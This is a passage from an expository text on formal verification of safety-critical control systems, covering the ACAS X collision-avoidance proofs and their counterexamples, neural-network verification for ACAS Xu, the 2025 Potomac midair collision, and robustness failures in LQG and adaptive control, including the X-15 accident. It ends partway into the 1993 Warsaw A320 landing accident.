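Tools that compute reachable sets require more trust. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (Hellwig, Schäfer and colleagues, 2025) names two weaknesses. The tools use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers to a fixed number of digits, so a computed set may be slightly too small. Developers have also tuned the code for speed, which makes it impractical to verify. Rounding is usually the lesser worry. In the car example, it would change the stopping distance by less than the width of an atom, whereas the wet road changes it by eight metres. A programming error could change the distance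 by any amount.

Hellwig and colleagues propose using the fast tools to find certificates and KeYmaera X to check them. For instance, a numerical solver finds a matrix showing that one zonotope lies inside another, with a small margin to absorb rounding, and KeYmaera X then only has to check a few exact inequalities. They tried the approach on a sliding mass and a simplified jet engine, each with two state variables. In these trials they confirmed the containment by looking at a plot, though they note that their theorem would supply the formal proof.

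## What has been proved about aircraft collision avoidance?

Researchers have also applied these methods to ACAS X, an airborne collision avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began developing to succeed TCAS, which large passenger aircraft carry today. Both systems track nearby aircraft and, when there is a risk of collision, issue instructions to the pilot to change or hold the aircraft's vertical speed. *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) describes a verification done with the developers while the design could still change.

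### A table of scores

Engineers call the aircraft that carries the system the ownship and the other aircraft the intruder. They count it as a near mid-air collision when the two come within 500 ft of each other horizontally and 100 ft vertically (about 150 and 30 metres). These distances define a flat disc centred on the ownship, 1,000 ft across and 200 ft thick. The safety property is that the intruder never enters this disc.

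TCAS bases its advice on geometric rules about flight paths, whereas ACAS X uses a table computed in advance. The developers of ACAS X modelled encounters as a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends on the present state, the action taken and chance. The model includes the probabilities that each aircraft will climb, descend or turn, with or without an advisory. A near collision carries a large penalty, and an advisory carries a small one because needless alerts distract pilots. An optimisation program then filled the table with the expected score over the rest of the encounter for each possible advisory in each state on a grid. In flight, ACAS X interpolates between the nearest grid points and issues the advisory with the best score.

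There are 16 advisories, all about vertical speed. "Climb 1,500" means the pilot should climb at 1,500 ft/min or faster, and "do not climb" rules out any upward speed. A further message, "clear of conflict", means the pilot need not do anything.

Optimising the scores can still leave the table unsafe, because the program minimises an average and may allow a bad outcome in a rare encounter in return for fewer alerts in common ones. No table could be safe everywhere, because no advisory can save two aircraft that are flying head-on at the same altitude and are already too close. Jeannin and colleagues therefore set out to determine where the advice is safe.

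### What the proof assumes

Their model of an encounter rests on these assumptions:

- ACAS X knows the exact position and velocity of both aircraft.
- The intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed, including its vertical speed. It never reacts, so it cannot have a collision avoidance system of its own.
- The ownship does not turn or change its horizontal speed.
- The pilot starts to comply within 5 seconds and changes vertical speed at a quarter of $g$ or more (about 8 ft/s²) until it reaches the advised range. For advisories that strengthen an earlier one, the figures are 3 seconds and a third of $g$.
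- The pilot goes on complying until the next advisory.

Within these limits, the pilot may respond harder than the minimum, and during the delay the ownship may accelerate up or down at up to a third of $g$. The proof covers every such response, just as the tank's proof covered every permitted flow.

Jeannin and colleagues defend the assumption of straight flight by saying that most planes fly straight most of the time. That is reasonable for cruising, but aircraft turn a lot near airports. The assumption that pilots comply with collision-avoidance instructions has also failed in practice. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen, in southern Germany, after TCAS and the air traffic controller gave conflicting instructions and one crew followed the controller.

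### Safe regions

For each advisory, the researchers worked out a safe region, the set of positions and speeds from which obeying that advisory prevents a near collision. One example is the safe region for "Climb 1,500" when the pilot reacts at once.

The least that the pilot can do is accelerate upwards at exactly $a_{\min} = g/4$ until the vertical speed reaches the advised value $u$, and then hold it. If the ownship starts with vertical speed $v$, it has then risen, after $t$ seconds, by

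$$n(t) = \begin{cases} vt + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\min}t^2 & \text{while } t \le (u-v)/a_{\min},\\[4pt] ut - \dfrac{(u-v)^2}{2a_{\min}} & \text{afterwards.}\end{cases}$$

Every other permitted response keeps the ownship at or above this path. An intruder is therefore safe if it always stays either below or to one side of a disc that moves along the path. If the intruder starts $r$ feet ahead and $z$ feet above, and the horizontal gap closes at $s$ feet per second, the condition is

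$$\text{for every } t \ge 0:\quad |r - st| > 500 \ \text{ or }\ z - n(t) < -100.$$

Vertical speeds are relative to the intruder, so the formula can treat a climbing or descending intruder as if it were flying level. For an advisory that limits the climb, $n(t)$ is the highest permitted path, and the second condition becomes $z - n(t) > 100$.

These formulas describe a head-on encounter in a vertical plane, but they also apply in three dimensions. Because both aircraft fly straight, the intruder's path relative to the ownship is a straight line when seen from above. If that line passes more than 500 ft from the ownship, there is no conflict. Otherwise, the formulas apply to the vertical slice along the line, with the disc narrowed to the part that the line crosses.

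The proof itself is about a program in differential dynamic logic, the language used for the tank and the car:

$$\Big(\big(?\mathit{true}\,\cup\,(u := *;\ (w := 1 \cup w := -1);\ ?C)\big);\ a := *;\ \{r' = -s,\ z' = -v,\ v' = a\ \&\ wv \ge wu \vee wa \ge a_{\min}\}\Big)^{*}$$

In each cycle, ACAS X either keeps the current advisory or issues any new one that meets $C$, the condition for the safe region. The number $w$ is $1$ if the pilot must stay above the vertical speed $u$ and $-1$ if the pilot must stay below it. The pilot then chooses any acceleration $a$, but the condition after the ampersand requires the ownship to have reached the advised range of vertical speeds or to be accelerating towards it fast enough. Jeannin and colleagues used an earlier version of KeYmaera X to prove that if an encounter starts in a safe region, no run of this program leads to a near collision. The equation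 $r' = -s$, with $s$ constant, expresses the assumption that neither aircraft turns.

The researchers extended the proof to cover pilots who react late and the advisory "clear of conflict". That advisory counts as safe if some other advisory will still be safe one second later, when ACAS X can next issue one.

This theorem does not depend on the score table, so it applies to any collision avoidance system that follows the rule. The delay, acceleration and disc size are symbols in the proof, so analysts can change their values without redoing the proof.

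### 648 billion comparisons

The researchers still had to find out whether the table keeps to the rule. They examined version XA of ACAS X, for manned aircraft, in a development release called run 13. Its grid has 187 horizontal angles, 37 horizontal speeds, 101 distances, 25 vertical speeds for each aircraft, 45 height differences and 33 states of the previous advisory. That makes

$$187 \times 37 \times 101 \times 25 \times 25 \times 45 \times 33 = 648{,}591{,}384{,}375$$

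points. Checking the condition above at every point would be slow, because it refers to all future times. The researchers therefore worked out the edges of each region by hand, as pieces of parabolas and straight lines, and proved that the two descriptions agree. Each check then took only a little arithmetic.

They call a point a counterexample if the table's advisory is outside its safe region and some other advisory would have been inside.

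| | Pilot reacts after 3 seconds | Pilot reacts at once |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, or beyond rescue by any advisory | 97.7% (about 633.4 billion points) | 97.6% (about 633.0 billion points) |
| Counterexamples | 2.3% (about 15.2 billion points) | 2.4% (about 15.6 billion points) |

The 97.7% figure combines points where the advice is safe with points where no advice would help, and the published totals do not separate them. This may be why the slower pilot produces slightly fewer counterexamples. A 3-second delay leaves fewer situations in which any advisory could keep the aircraft safe, and situations in which none could are not counted as counterexamples.

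The percentages are also shares of grid points, so they don't directly measure what happens in flights. The developers placed the points more densely where they expected danger. Height differences, for instance, are 50 ft apart up to 400 ft, but the last step is 4,000 ft. Every point counts equally, however rarely aircraft are in the situation it represents. In one published counterexample, the ownship is climbing at 10,000 ft/min, several times the usual rate for an airliner.

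The comparison also does not cover states between grid points. ACAS X interpolates scores there, so an advisory can score best in the middle of a grid cell without scoring best at any corner.

### Levelling off into the intruder's path

One counterexample, from the run in which the pilot reacts at once, led to a design change. In it, the intruder is 4,000 ft ahead of the ownship and 1,200 ft above it, descending at 3,000 ft/min (50 ft/s). The ownship is climbing at the same rate, and the horizontal gap is closing at 180 ft/s.

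If both aircraft carry on as they are, they pass through the same altitude after 12 seconds, while still 1,840 ft apart horizontally. The horizontal gap shrinks to 500 ft after 19.4 seconds, but by then the intruder is 744 ft below, so there is no conflict.

The table, however, advises "do not climb". At 8 ft/s² the pilot takes about 6 seconds to level off, and the ownship gains $50^2/(2 \times 8) \approx 156$ ft in the process. From then on, the intruder's height above the ownship is

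$$1200 - 156 - 50t = 1044 - 50t.$$

After 19.4 seconds this is 72 ft, so the intruder enters the disc. At 22.2 seconds it passes almost directly underneath the ownship, about 67 ft below. Without the advisory, the two aircraft would have crossed at a comfortable distance instead of nearly colliding.

Checking the same numbers against the safe regions reveals this. "Do not climb" requires the intruder to stay more than 100 ft above the highest permitted path, but it was only 72 ft above. "Maintain climb" was a safe alternative, because it requires the intruder to be more than 100 ft below the lowest permitted path, and it was 744 ft below.

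The researchers examined the table and found that a major cause was an inaccurate estimate of when the aircraft would meet horizontally. As a result, the development team began to improve the timing estimates. I think this case is better evidence of the method's usefulness than either percentage in the results.

### Dangers that exist only in the model

Some of the 15 billion counterexamples are false alarms. In one published case, the intruder is 1,000 ft above the ownship and 150 ft away horizontally, and is descending at 3,000 ft/min. The table gives "clear of conflict". In the model, the pilot happens to climb for one second, then receives an advisory to descend at 1,500 ft/min and follows it from then on. About half a minute later, the aircraft are 484 ft apart horizontally and 99.84 ft apart vertically. This counts as a near collision because the vertical separation is about two inches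 below the 100 ft limit.

Jeannin and colleagues say that the lack of an advisory in this state may add to the risk. But ACAS X would have had half a minute to strengthen the advice to 2,500 ft/min. If it had done so within the first ten seconds, the intruder would then have gained on the ownship at only 500 ft/min, and would still have been hundreds of feet above the ownship when it left the 500-ft circle.

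The researchers acknowledge that their model doesn't fully match reality. In many of their counterexamples, ACAS X would issue a later advisory that corrects the first, but the model treats each advisory as permanent. The model also includes pilots who do the worst possible thing during the delay. It leaves out the corrections that ACAS X makes to the table's scores in flight, for example when the ground is close, and the possibility that the intruder turns away.

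A finding of danger therefore depends on the model as much as a finding of safety does. A false assurance is the more serious error because it can lead to a crash, while a false alarm wastes an analyst's time. But when there are billions of counterexamples, false alarms can hide the real faults. The researchers sorted the counterexamples into categories and turned them into stress tests for simulation.

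### Relaxing the assumptions

The first assumption researchers dropped was that each advisory must be safe forever. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (2016, journal issue 2017), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues accept an advisory if ACAS X can still correct it in time with another. This suits advisories such as "do not climb", which mainly stop a pilot from making things worse. Such advice may be sensible for ten seconds even if following it indefinitely would be unsafe. The new regions are larger, so fewer advisories fail the test, and the remaining failures are more likely to matter.

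Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues (2017) then considered turning aircraft in *Formally Verified Safe Vertical Maneuvers for Non-deterministic, Accelerating Aircraft Dynamics*, by separating the vertical part of the problem from the horizontal part. Their vertical proof needs only the times when the aircraft might be close horizontally, and a separate analysis of turning flight can supply those times. The separation also let them consider coordinated advisories to two aircraft and encounters with more than two. They used the method to evaluate run 15 on a subset of its states.

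An intruder that changes its vertical speed is harder to deal with, because its pilot may do so at the worst moment. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2022) treats the encounter as a game between two players who decide independently, much as Hamilton–Jacobi reachability does. It gives conditions on the starting positions and speeds, and proves that the ownship always has a manoeuvre that avoids a collision when those conditions hold.

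This theorem covers far more intruders than the one from 2015, but it shows only that a safe manoeuvre exists. A separate comparison would have to show that the ACAS X table selects it. The theorem's conditions must also be stricter, because an ownship needs more room to be safe from an intruder that can do anything within its limits than from one that flies straight.

### Neural networks in place of the table

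ACAS Xu, the variant for unmanned aircraft, can advise turns. An early version of its table of scores took up more than 2 gigabytes, a lot for certified aircraft hardware, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the scores in about 3 megabytes. The networks only approximate the table, and nobody can tell from their weights where the approximation is poor.

Each network takes five numbers (the distance to the intruder, two angles and two speeds) and returns scores for five advisories. It computes the scores using 300 units, each of which passes on its input if it is positive and returns zero otherwise. For any fixed combination of units returning zero, the network is a linear function and easy to analyse, but there are $2^{300}$ possible combinations. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) adapts the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear problems, to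 split a unit into its two cases only when necessary, so many combinations never need checking.

They used this method to prove, for example, that one of the networks always advises a strong right turn if the intruder is 250 to 400 ft away, ahead and slightly to the left, and flying in almost exactly the opposite direction. They also found violations. One rule was that, when the aircraft are far apart vertically and the previous advice was a weak left turn, the network should either repeat that advice or give "clear of conflict". Reluplex found an input for which it did neither.

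These statements relate five input numbers to an advisory and include no model of how the aircraft move. Whether a strong right turn prevents a collision depends on how fast the aircraft turns and what the network advises a second later. In the example, the aircraft are already closer than the 500 ft separation that the system is supposed to maintain.

Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, accounted for how the aircraft move. They divided the possible states into small cells and used tools such as Reluplex to find every advisory a network might give within each cell. From limits on how the aircraft can move, they then computed which cells an encounter could reach next, and repeated the process to see whether any path led to a near collision. They proved that networks inspired by ACAS X were safe if the aircraft's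 motion stayed within certain limits. When they loosened those limits, they found potentially unsafe encounters.

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) showed that the networks Reluplex had made famous can let aircraft collide. They rounded the networks' inputs to a grid, so that each cell had only one advisory, and worked backwards from collisions to find the states that could lead to them. Their assumptions favoured the system, with perfect sensors, instant obedience to advisories, ideal turns and an intruder that only flies straight. Where this method could not prove safety, they refined the grid until they found encounters that also ended in a collision without rounding.

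That last step rules out false alarms caused by rounding. Since the assumptions were generous, a pessimistic model is also an unlikely explanation for the collisions. The finding applies to an early prototype, not to the ACAS Xu standard. But the prototype's networks could still steer an aircraft into a collision after researchers had spent five years proving individual properties of them.

### Washington, 29 January 2025

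On the evening of 29 January 2025, an American Airlines regional jet was about to land at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport when it collided with a US Army Black Hawk helicopter over the Potomac River. All 64 people on the jet and all three in the helicopter died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American aviation accidents, published its findings a year later.

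The jet carried TCAS, which issues traffic advisories to warn the crew that another aircraft is close, and resolution advisories to command a climb, a descent or some other change in vertical speed. According to NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), a descending aircraft receives no resolution advisories below 900 ft above the ground. The jet was at 448 ft when its crew heard "Traffic, traffic". Airlines train crews not to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone, and these pilots were busy lining up with the runway at night. The aircraft collided 19 seconds after the alert, at about 278 ft.

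The NTSB reconstructed what information other equipment could have given the crews. Some of this equipment relies on ADS-B, a system in which aircraft broadcast their positions (ADS-B Out) and other aircraft can receive them (ADS-B In).

| Seconds before the collision | Alert | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | First alert to the jet from an ADS-B In display | Simulated |
| 48 | Alert on the helicopter crew's tablets | Simulated |
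| 35 | Second alert to the jet from an ADS-B In display | Simulated |
| About 27 | Traffic advisory to the jet from ACAS Xa, the airliner version of ACAS X | Simulated |
| 26 | Conflict alert in the control tower | Yes |
| 19 | TCAS traffic advisory to the jet | Yes |

The jet's crew did not detect the helicopter until about one second before impact. The helicopter pilots' helmets could not receive audio from the tablets, and Army pilots said they did not watch the screens while flying low along the river.

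The NTSB concluded that TCAS "operated as designed" but was ineffective because of its altitude limits and alert criteria. Engineers had set the limits because aircraft waiting on the ground could trigger commands in landing aircraft. Modern transponders can report whether an aircraft is on the ground, which can reduce these nuisance alerts, but nobody lowered the limits.

ACAS Xa has the same limits, so it would not have issued a command either. This could not have been established from the proofs about the table, because they cover what happens when a pilot receives an advisory and obeys it, and the comparison with the table left out the corrections ACAS X makes near the ground. The jet was also turning towards the runway half a minute before the collision, which the 2015 model excludes.

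MIT Lincoln Laboratory ran simulations for the NTSB of the encounter with different equipment, running each configuration at least 100 times with varied sensor errors. Allowing TCAS to issue commands down to 300 ft reduced the risk of a near mid-air collision by more than 65%. ACAS Xa with the same 300 ft limit reduced it by more than 90%. ACAS Xr, a version for helicopters that is still in development, reduced it by more than 50% when fitted to the Black Hawk, with no change to the jet's limits.

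These figures apply to variations on a single encounter and, like the proofs, depend on the assumption that pilots obey a command within 5 seconds. They also do not measure how many unnecessary commands a lower limit would cause on ordinary landings, when a sudden climb has its own risks. The NTSB therefore asked the FAA to evaluate lower limits first and to require them only if they turn out to be safe.

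Better collision avoidance would have been a last line of defence. The NTSB attributed the accident chiefly to a helicopter route that the FAA had placed close to a runway approach, and to an air traffic system that relied too heavily on pilots seeing and avoiding one another. It listed the limitations of the alerting systems as a contributing factor.

### What aircraft must carry

In 2015 Jeannin and colleagues expected ACAS X to be in operation around 2020. The technical standard for ACAS Xa was complete in 2018, but no aircraft was using the system in service when the NTSB published its report in January 2026. European regulators did not accept the standard until March 2025, and Boeing and Airbus would not install equipment they could not certify in Europe. US rules still require only TCAS on large airliners. The NTSB recommended that the FAA require ACAS X on new aircraft and retrofits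 for existing ones.

Congress has so far taken up only part of this. Walsh (2026) reports in *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements* that its negotiators agreed on the final text of the ROTOR Act on 7 December 2026. Aircraft that must already broadcast their positions would also have to carry ADS-B In by 31 December 2031. Daleo (2026) reports in *Congress Strikes Deal on ADS-B Legislation* that larger aircraft would need a built-in cockpit system with audible and visual alerts, while some others could use portable devices. Daleo adds that 47 of the NTSB's 50 recommendations remain open.

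The bill only directs the FAA to draw up a plan for advancing ACAS X. ADS-B In shows pilots where other aircraft are and can warn them aloud, but it does not tell them to climb or descend, so the bill would not by itself provide the command that was missing over the Potomac. Congress had not passed the bill as of 8 December, and IANS's *US lawmakers reach aviation safety deal* (2026) reports that the FAA would have a year after enactment just to propose the equipment rule.

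## What goes wrong when the real system departs from the model?

The jet over the Potomac was plainly outside what the ACAS X proofs covered. Most mismatches are less obvious. The plant behaves almost as modeled, but one line of the proof no longer holds.

The barrier method shows which line. Suppose the controller responds to the state $x$ with the command $\kappa(x)$, and the model is $x' = f(x, \kappa(x), w)$, with disturbances $w$ from a set $W$. To show that $h$ never becomes negative, the proof needs

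$$\nabla h(x)\cdot f(x,\kappa(x),w)\ \ge\ 0 \quad\text{whenever } h(x)=0 \text{ and } w\in W.$$

Each kind of mismatch changes something in this inequality:

| Mismatch | What happens in reality | An instance |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong parameter | The plant follows $f$ with different numbers in it | An actuator delivers 1% more than the controller commands |
| Unmodelled dynamics | The plant has further variables $z$ that $f$ leaves out | A plant responds through an extra lag of a fraction of a second |
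| Disturbance outside the assumed range | $w$ is not in $W$ | An aircraft lands with a tailwind after the tower has reported a headwind |
| Delay | The command is $\kappa(x(t-\tau))$, based on an old state | Spoilers open nine seconds after the first wheels touch the runway |
| Sensor error | The command is $\kappa(x+n)$, based on a wrong state | A sensor reads 59° more than its twin on the other side of the aircraft |
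| Actuator limit | The plant receives only as much of $\kappa(x)$ as the machinery can deliver | Control surfaces can't move faster than 26° per second |

The model of the braking car on a wet road had a wrong parameter, and lowering its value repaired the proof. Engineers can handle delays, sensor errors, disturbances and actuator limits in much the same way, by bounding each one and reworking the proof. Unmodelled dynamics are harder to handle. The function $h$ depends only on $x$, so if the danger lies in $z$, $h$ can be well above zero while the plant approaches an unsafe state. Engineers also have to know that $z$ exists before they can bound it.

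### An optimal controller with almost no tolerance

The size of the mismatch does not reliably predict the damage. In the 1970s control engineers had good reason to think otherwise, because they had proved a theorem about the linear-quadratic regulator. This controller minimises the average of a quadratic cost that penalises deviations of the state and the effort spent correcting them. If sensors measure every state variable, the regulator keeps a linear plant stable even when the actuator delivers only half of what the controller commands, or any larger amount.

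Sensors rarely measure everything, and their readings are noisy. Engineers therefore added a Kalman filter, a program that estimates the full state by combining the measurements with predictions from the model. The combination, called LQG (linear-quadratic-Gaussian) control, is also optimal, meaning that no other controller has a lower average cost if the model is right. But in 1978 John Doyle, working for Honeywell, showed with a small counterexample that LQG control, unlike the regulator alone, guarantees no tolerance of error.

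His plant has two state variables, one command $u$ and one measurement $y$:

$$x_1' = x_1 + x_2 + w, \qquad x_2' = x_2 + u + w, \qquad y = x_1 + v.$$

Here $w$ is a random disturbance of intensity $\sigma$, and $v$ is sensor noise of intensity 1. The controller minimises the average of $q(x_1+x_2)^2 + u^2$, so a large $q$ means accuracy matters more than effort. The optimal command is $-f$ times the sum of the two estimated states, with $f = 2 + \sqrt{4+q}$. The filter corrects both estimates by $d$ times the difference between the measured and predicted values of $y$, with $d = 2 + \sqrt{4+\sigma}$.

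Now suppose that the real actuator multiplies every command by $m$, while the filter goes on using $m = 1$. The plant and filter together have four variables, and they are stable only if every coefficient of a certain polynomial is positive. The constant coefficient is

$$1 + (1-m)\,df,$$

so $m$ has to be less than $1 + 1/(df)$. With $q = \sigma = 60$, both $f$ and $d$ are 10, and the limit is 1.01. An actuator more than 1% stronger than the model's makes the system unstable. (One that is about 7% weaker does so too.) With $q = \sigma = 9{,}996$, the limit is about 1.0001, and larger values bring it as close to 1 as anyone likes.

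The problem arises because the filter uses the model's actuator to predict each command's effect, and attributes any difference from the prediction to noise and disturbances. When $f$ and $d$ are both large, a small mismatch between the real actuator and the model causes a large wrong correction to the estimates, which leads to a large wrong command.

In Doyle's example, the tolerance shrinks when the designer asks for more accuracy (a larger $q$) or designs for heavier disturbances (a larger $\sigma$). Doyle remarked that control engineers had often treated these choices as ways of making a design less sensitive. Not all LQG controllers are this fragile. With $q = \sigma = 1$ the same plant tolerates an actuator 5% too strong, and other plants may tolerate much more. But the designer has to check each case, because optimality for one model doesn't guarantee that a controller will work on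 a slightly different one.

### Adaptive controllers that drifted into instability

An adaptive controller adjusts itself while it runs, so it doesn't need to start with the right parameter values. By 1980 several groups had proved that such controllers stay stable for any plant in a broad class, whatever its parameters. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, examined what happens to those guarantees when the plant is slightly outside the class.

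In their main example the designer takes the plant to be $y' = -y + 2u$ and wants its output $y$ to follow a reference model $y_m' = -3y_m + 3r$, where $r$ is the signal that the operator supplies. The controller is

$$u = k_r r + k_y y.$$

A designer who knew the plant's numbers would choose $k_r = 1.5$ and $k_y = -1$, which make the plant behave exactly like the reference model. The adaptive controller has to find these gains itself. It compares the output with the reference model, takes the error $e = y - y_m$, and adjusts the gains by

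$$k_r' = -r\,e, \qquad k_y' = -y\,e.$$

The usual proof is a Lyapunov argument, like the ones for barrier functions. Take half the squared error plus the squared distances of the gains from their ideal values:

$$V = \tfrac{1}{2}e^2 + (k_r - 1.5)^2 + (k_y + 1)^2.$$

The derivative is $V' = -3e^2$, so $V$ never increases. The gains therefore stay within a fixed distance of the ideal ones, and the error goes to zero. This holds even when the plant's parameters are unknown.

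The plant that Rohrs and colleagues simulated was

$$\frac{2}{s+1} \cdot \frac{229}{s^2 + 30s + 229}.$$

This is the standard notation for a chain of two stages, in which $s$ stands for taking a derivative. The designer modelled the left-hand stage. The right-hand stage passes a steady command through unchanged, and when the command changes, its transients fade with a time constant of about a fifteenth of a second. Because this stage is fifteen times faster than the modelled one and barely oscillates, most engineers would leave it out of the model.

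With the gains held fixed, the difference between the plant and the model is easy to calculate. In the model any negative $k_y$ is stable, and a more negative one only makes the plant respond faster. For the full plant, stability requires

$$31 \times 259 \;>\; 229 - 458\,k_y,$$

so the system becomes unstable once $k_y$ falls below about $-17$. The simulations start at $k_y = -0.65$, a long way from there, and according to the Lyapunov argument the gain can't travel that far.

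A small disturbance is enough to move it. Suppose that $r$ is a constant 2 and a hum of amplitude $a$ gets into the measured output, so that $y = 2 + a\sin\omega t$ and $e = a\sin\omega t$. Then

$$k_y' = -y\,e = -2a\sin\omega t - a^2\sin^2\omega t.$$

The error and the output contain the same hum, and the adjustment rule multiplies them together, so the hum changes the gain as if it were evidence about the plant. The $\sin\omega t$ term averages to zero, but the $\sin^2\omega t$ term never changes sign, so $k_y$ keeps falling. In the proof, the disturbance adds terms to $V'$, one of which grows with the gain errors, and the $-3e^2$ term does not limit that growth.

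The operator would notice very little at first. When $r$ is constant, every pair of gains with $k_r = \tfrac{1}{2} - k_y$ produces the right average output, and the gains drift along this line while the output looks settled.

| Reference $r$ | Disturbance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $0.3 + 1.85\sin 16.1t$ | None | Unstable |
| $0.3 + 2.0\sin 8t$ | None | No instability |
| 2 | $0.5\sin 16.1t$ | Unstable |
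| 2 | $0.5\sin 8t$ | Unstable after several minutes of drift |
| 0 | Constant 3 | Unstable after a longer drift |

The runs at 16.1 radians per second fail for a different reason. At that frequency, the fast stage adds enough lag that the plant's response trails the command by half a cycle, so each correction reinforces the error. The adaptation then acts like an amplifier whose strength at that frequency increases with time, and the oscillation keeps growing even while both gains are at values that would be stable if held constant. The original proofs exclude this by assuming that the designer knows how many stages the plant has, which allows the further assumption that the plant's response never trails the command by more than a quarter of a cycle.

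A smaller disturbance only delays the failure. The time to failure is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance left in the output, so a disturbance a tenth as large takes a hundred times as long to cause failure. An afternoon-long test could easily end before the failure occurs.

### The repairs and what they assume

In a commentary printed after the paper by Rohrs and colleagues, Karl Johan Åström, whose self-tuning regulator was among the algorithms criticised, said he thought their explanation did not capture the whole problem. A constant reference signal can determine only one parameter, but the controller was adjusting two, so they could drift along a line. A slow sinusoid determines both and stops the drift if it is strong enough to outweigh the noise. Åström's rule was "don't fit a model to bad data", so when the signal isn't informative, the controller can add small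 test movements of its own or stop adapting.

This repair assumes that someone can supply a strong, slow reference signal, which might be uncomfortable for passengers on an airliner. Rohrs and colleagues also warned that the tolerance gained this way may be extremely small, and that the inputs that destabilised their plant count as informative by the usual measure. The repair depends on the slow part of the signal dominating.

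Another repair, called projection, stops the gains at preset limits. In the example, a floor of $-10$ under $k_y$ would prevent the slow drift from reaching $-17$. But a designer who trusts the first-order model has no reason to choose $-10$ over $-100$, because in that model every negative gain is safe. Choosing the limit well takes some knowledge of the dynamics the model leaves out.

For decades nobody could say how much unmodelled dynamics a repaired controller would tolerate. *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics*, an MIT thesis, describes practically useful stability margins as a long-standing open problem, even though the foundations of robust adaptive control date from the early 1980s. It offers a solution for linear plants with constant parameters and state variables that can all be measured. *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, by Matsutani,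 Annaswamy and colleagues, derives stability margins for the same class of plants using a smooth form of projection. These results are progress on the problem that Rohrs posed, but an aircraft satisfies their assumptions only approximately and near one flight condition at a time.

### The X-15

The X-15 was a rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force flew from 1959 to 1968. It was one of the first aircraft with an adaptive controller, long before the theory was ready. The designs of the X-15 and the two airliners discussed after it each depended on a premise that turned out to be false. None of these aircraft had a formal proof of safety, so their accidents don't refute any theorem, but a proof would have needed the same premises.

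Only the third X-15 had the MH-96 adaptive autopilot. The aircraft flew from thick air to almost none, so the effect of its control surfaces varied enormously. To compensate, the MH-96 kept its gains as high as it could. It monitored its output for oscillation at the frequencies where instability was likely to appear, lowering the gains if the oscillation exceeded a threshold and raising them otherwise. Pilots generally rated the aircraft at least as highly as the two with fixed gains.

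On 15 November 1967 Major Michael Adams took the X-15 above 260,000 ft. Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the flight almost second by second in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. One minute after launch, arcing in the motor of an experiment on the wingtip disturbed the electrical system for nearly three minutes. The aircraft slowly yawed away from its heading. Adams reported a spin at 10:34:01, and the aircraft came out of it half a minute later in an inverted dive. Seven seconds after that, the MH-96 adaptive flight control system went into a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation that drove the control surfaces between the ends of their travel at their maximum rate of 26° per second. At 10:34:54 the aircraft began to break up, and Adams died.

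The maximum rate matters because it can delay corrections. A surface that swings smoothly through $\pm A$ degrees $n$ times a second has to reach a speed of $2\pi n A$ degrees per second. At one swing every two seconds, a surface limited to 26° per second can move at most about 8° either way. If the autopilot commands a larger swing, the surface falls behind the command, and once it is far enough behind, it pushes the aircraft in the direction the aircraft is already moving. The actuator's rate limit then produces the same half-cycle lag as in Rohrs's example.

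Barshi and colleagues conclude that the loads from this oscillation destroyed the aircraft, and that Adams would probably have prevented it by disengaging the MH-96 when he switched to manual control, as he was supposed to. They also describe problems beyond the autopilot. Nobody had required environmental testing of the experiment, because it was not considered critical to flight. Ground controllers told Adams he was looking good even though they saw erratic data. His main attitude display had two modes that looked alike but meant different things. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) describes electrical, flight-control and instrument failures that also affected the pilot's decisions. According to *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014), this was the only aerospace accident to have killed crew on a vehicle with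 adaptive flight control.

In another reanalysis, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky used simulations to test whether modern theory would have saved the aircraft. They first simulated the X-15 with a reconstruction of the MH-96, representing the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in the right-hand elevator 80 seconds into the flight. The simulated aircraft drifted off its heading, spun and crashed. When they replaced the MH-96 with what they call a provably correct adaptive controller, the aircraft completed the flight despite the same fault. They conclude that with such a controller, all of the programme's roughly 200 flights would have ended safely.

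That claim goes well beyond the evidence. The proof uses linear approximations to the aircraft's dynamics, made for the simulation at ten points along the planned flight path, and an aircraft in a spin has left that path. The adaptive law also needs preset bounds on its parameters and known limits on how far the control surfaces can move, set at 30° either way. The actuator model, as described, doesn't limit how fast the surfaces can move, but the real surfaces reached their speed limit before the aircraft broke up. In the simulation, the elevator stays weak for the rest of the flight, whereas the real electrical disturbance stopped eight seconds before Adams reported the spin.

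Dydek and colleagues show that their controller copes with a severe fault that defeats the older one. It handles the kind of parameter error that their model includes. Whether the controller would have survived that November flight depends on the rate limit, the pilot's display and several other things that their model omits.

### Warsaw, 1993

Spoilers are panels that rise from the wings after landing to reduce lift and press the wheels onto the runway. Thrust reversers turn the engines' thrust forwards. Either can be disastrous in the air, so software on the Airbus A320 keeps them locked until the aircraft is on the ground, which the software has to infer.

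The *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) describes when the aircraft's spoilers and reversers could deploy. The spoilers could extend if the shock absorbers on both main landing gears were compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kg on each, or if the wheels on both sides were turning faster than 72 knots. The reversers could deploy only if both shock absorbers were compressed, regardless of wheel speed.

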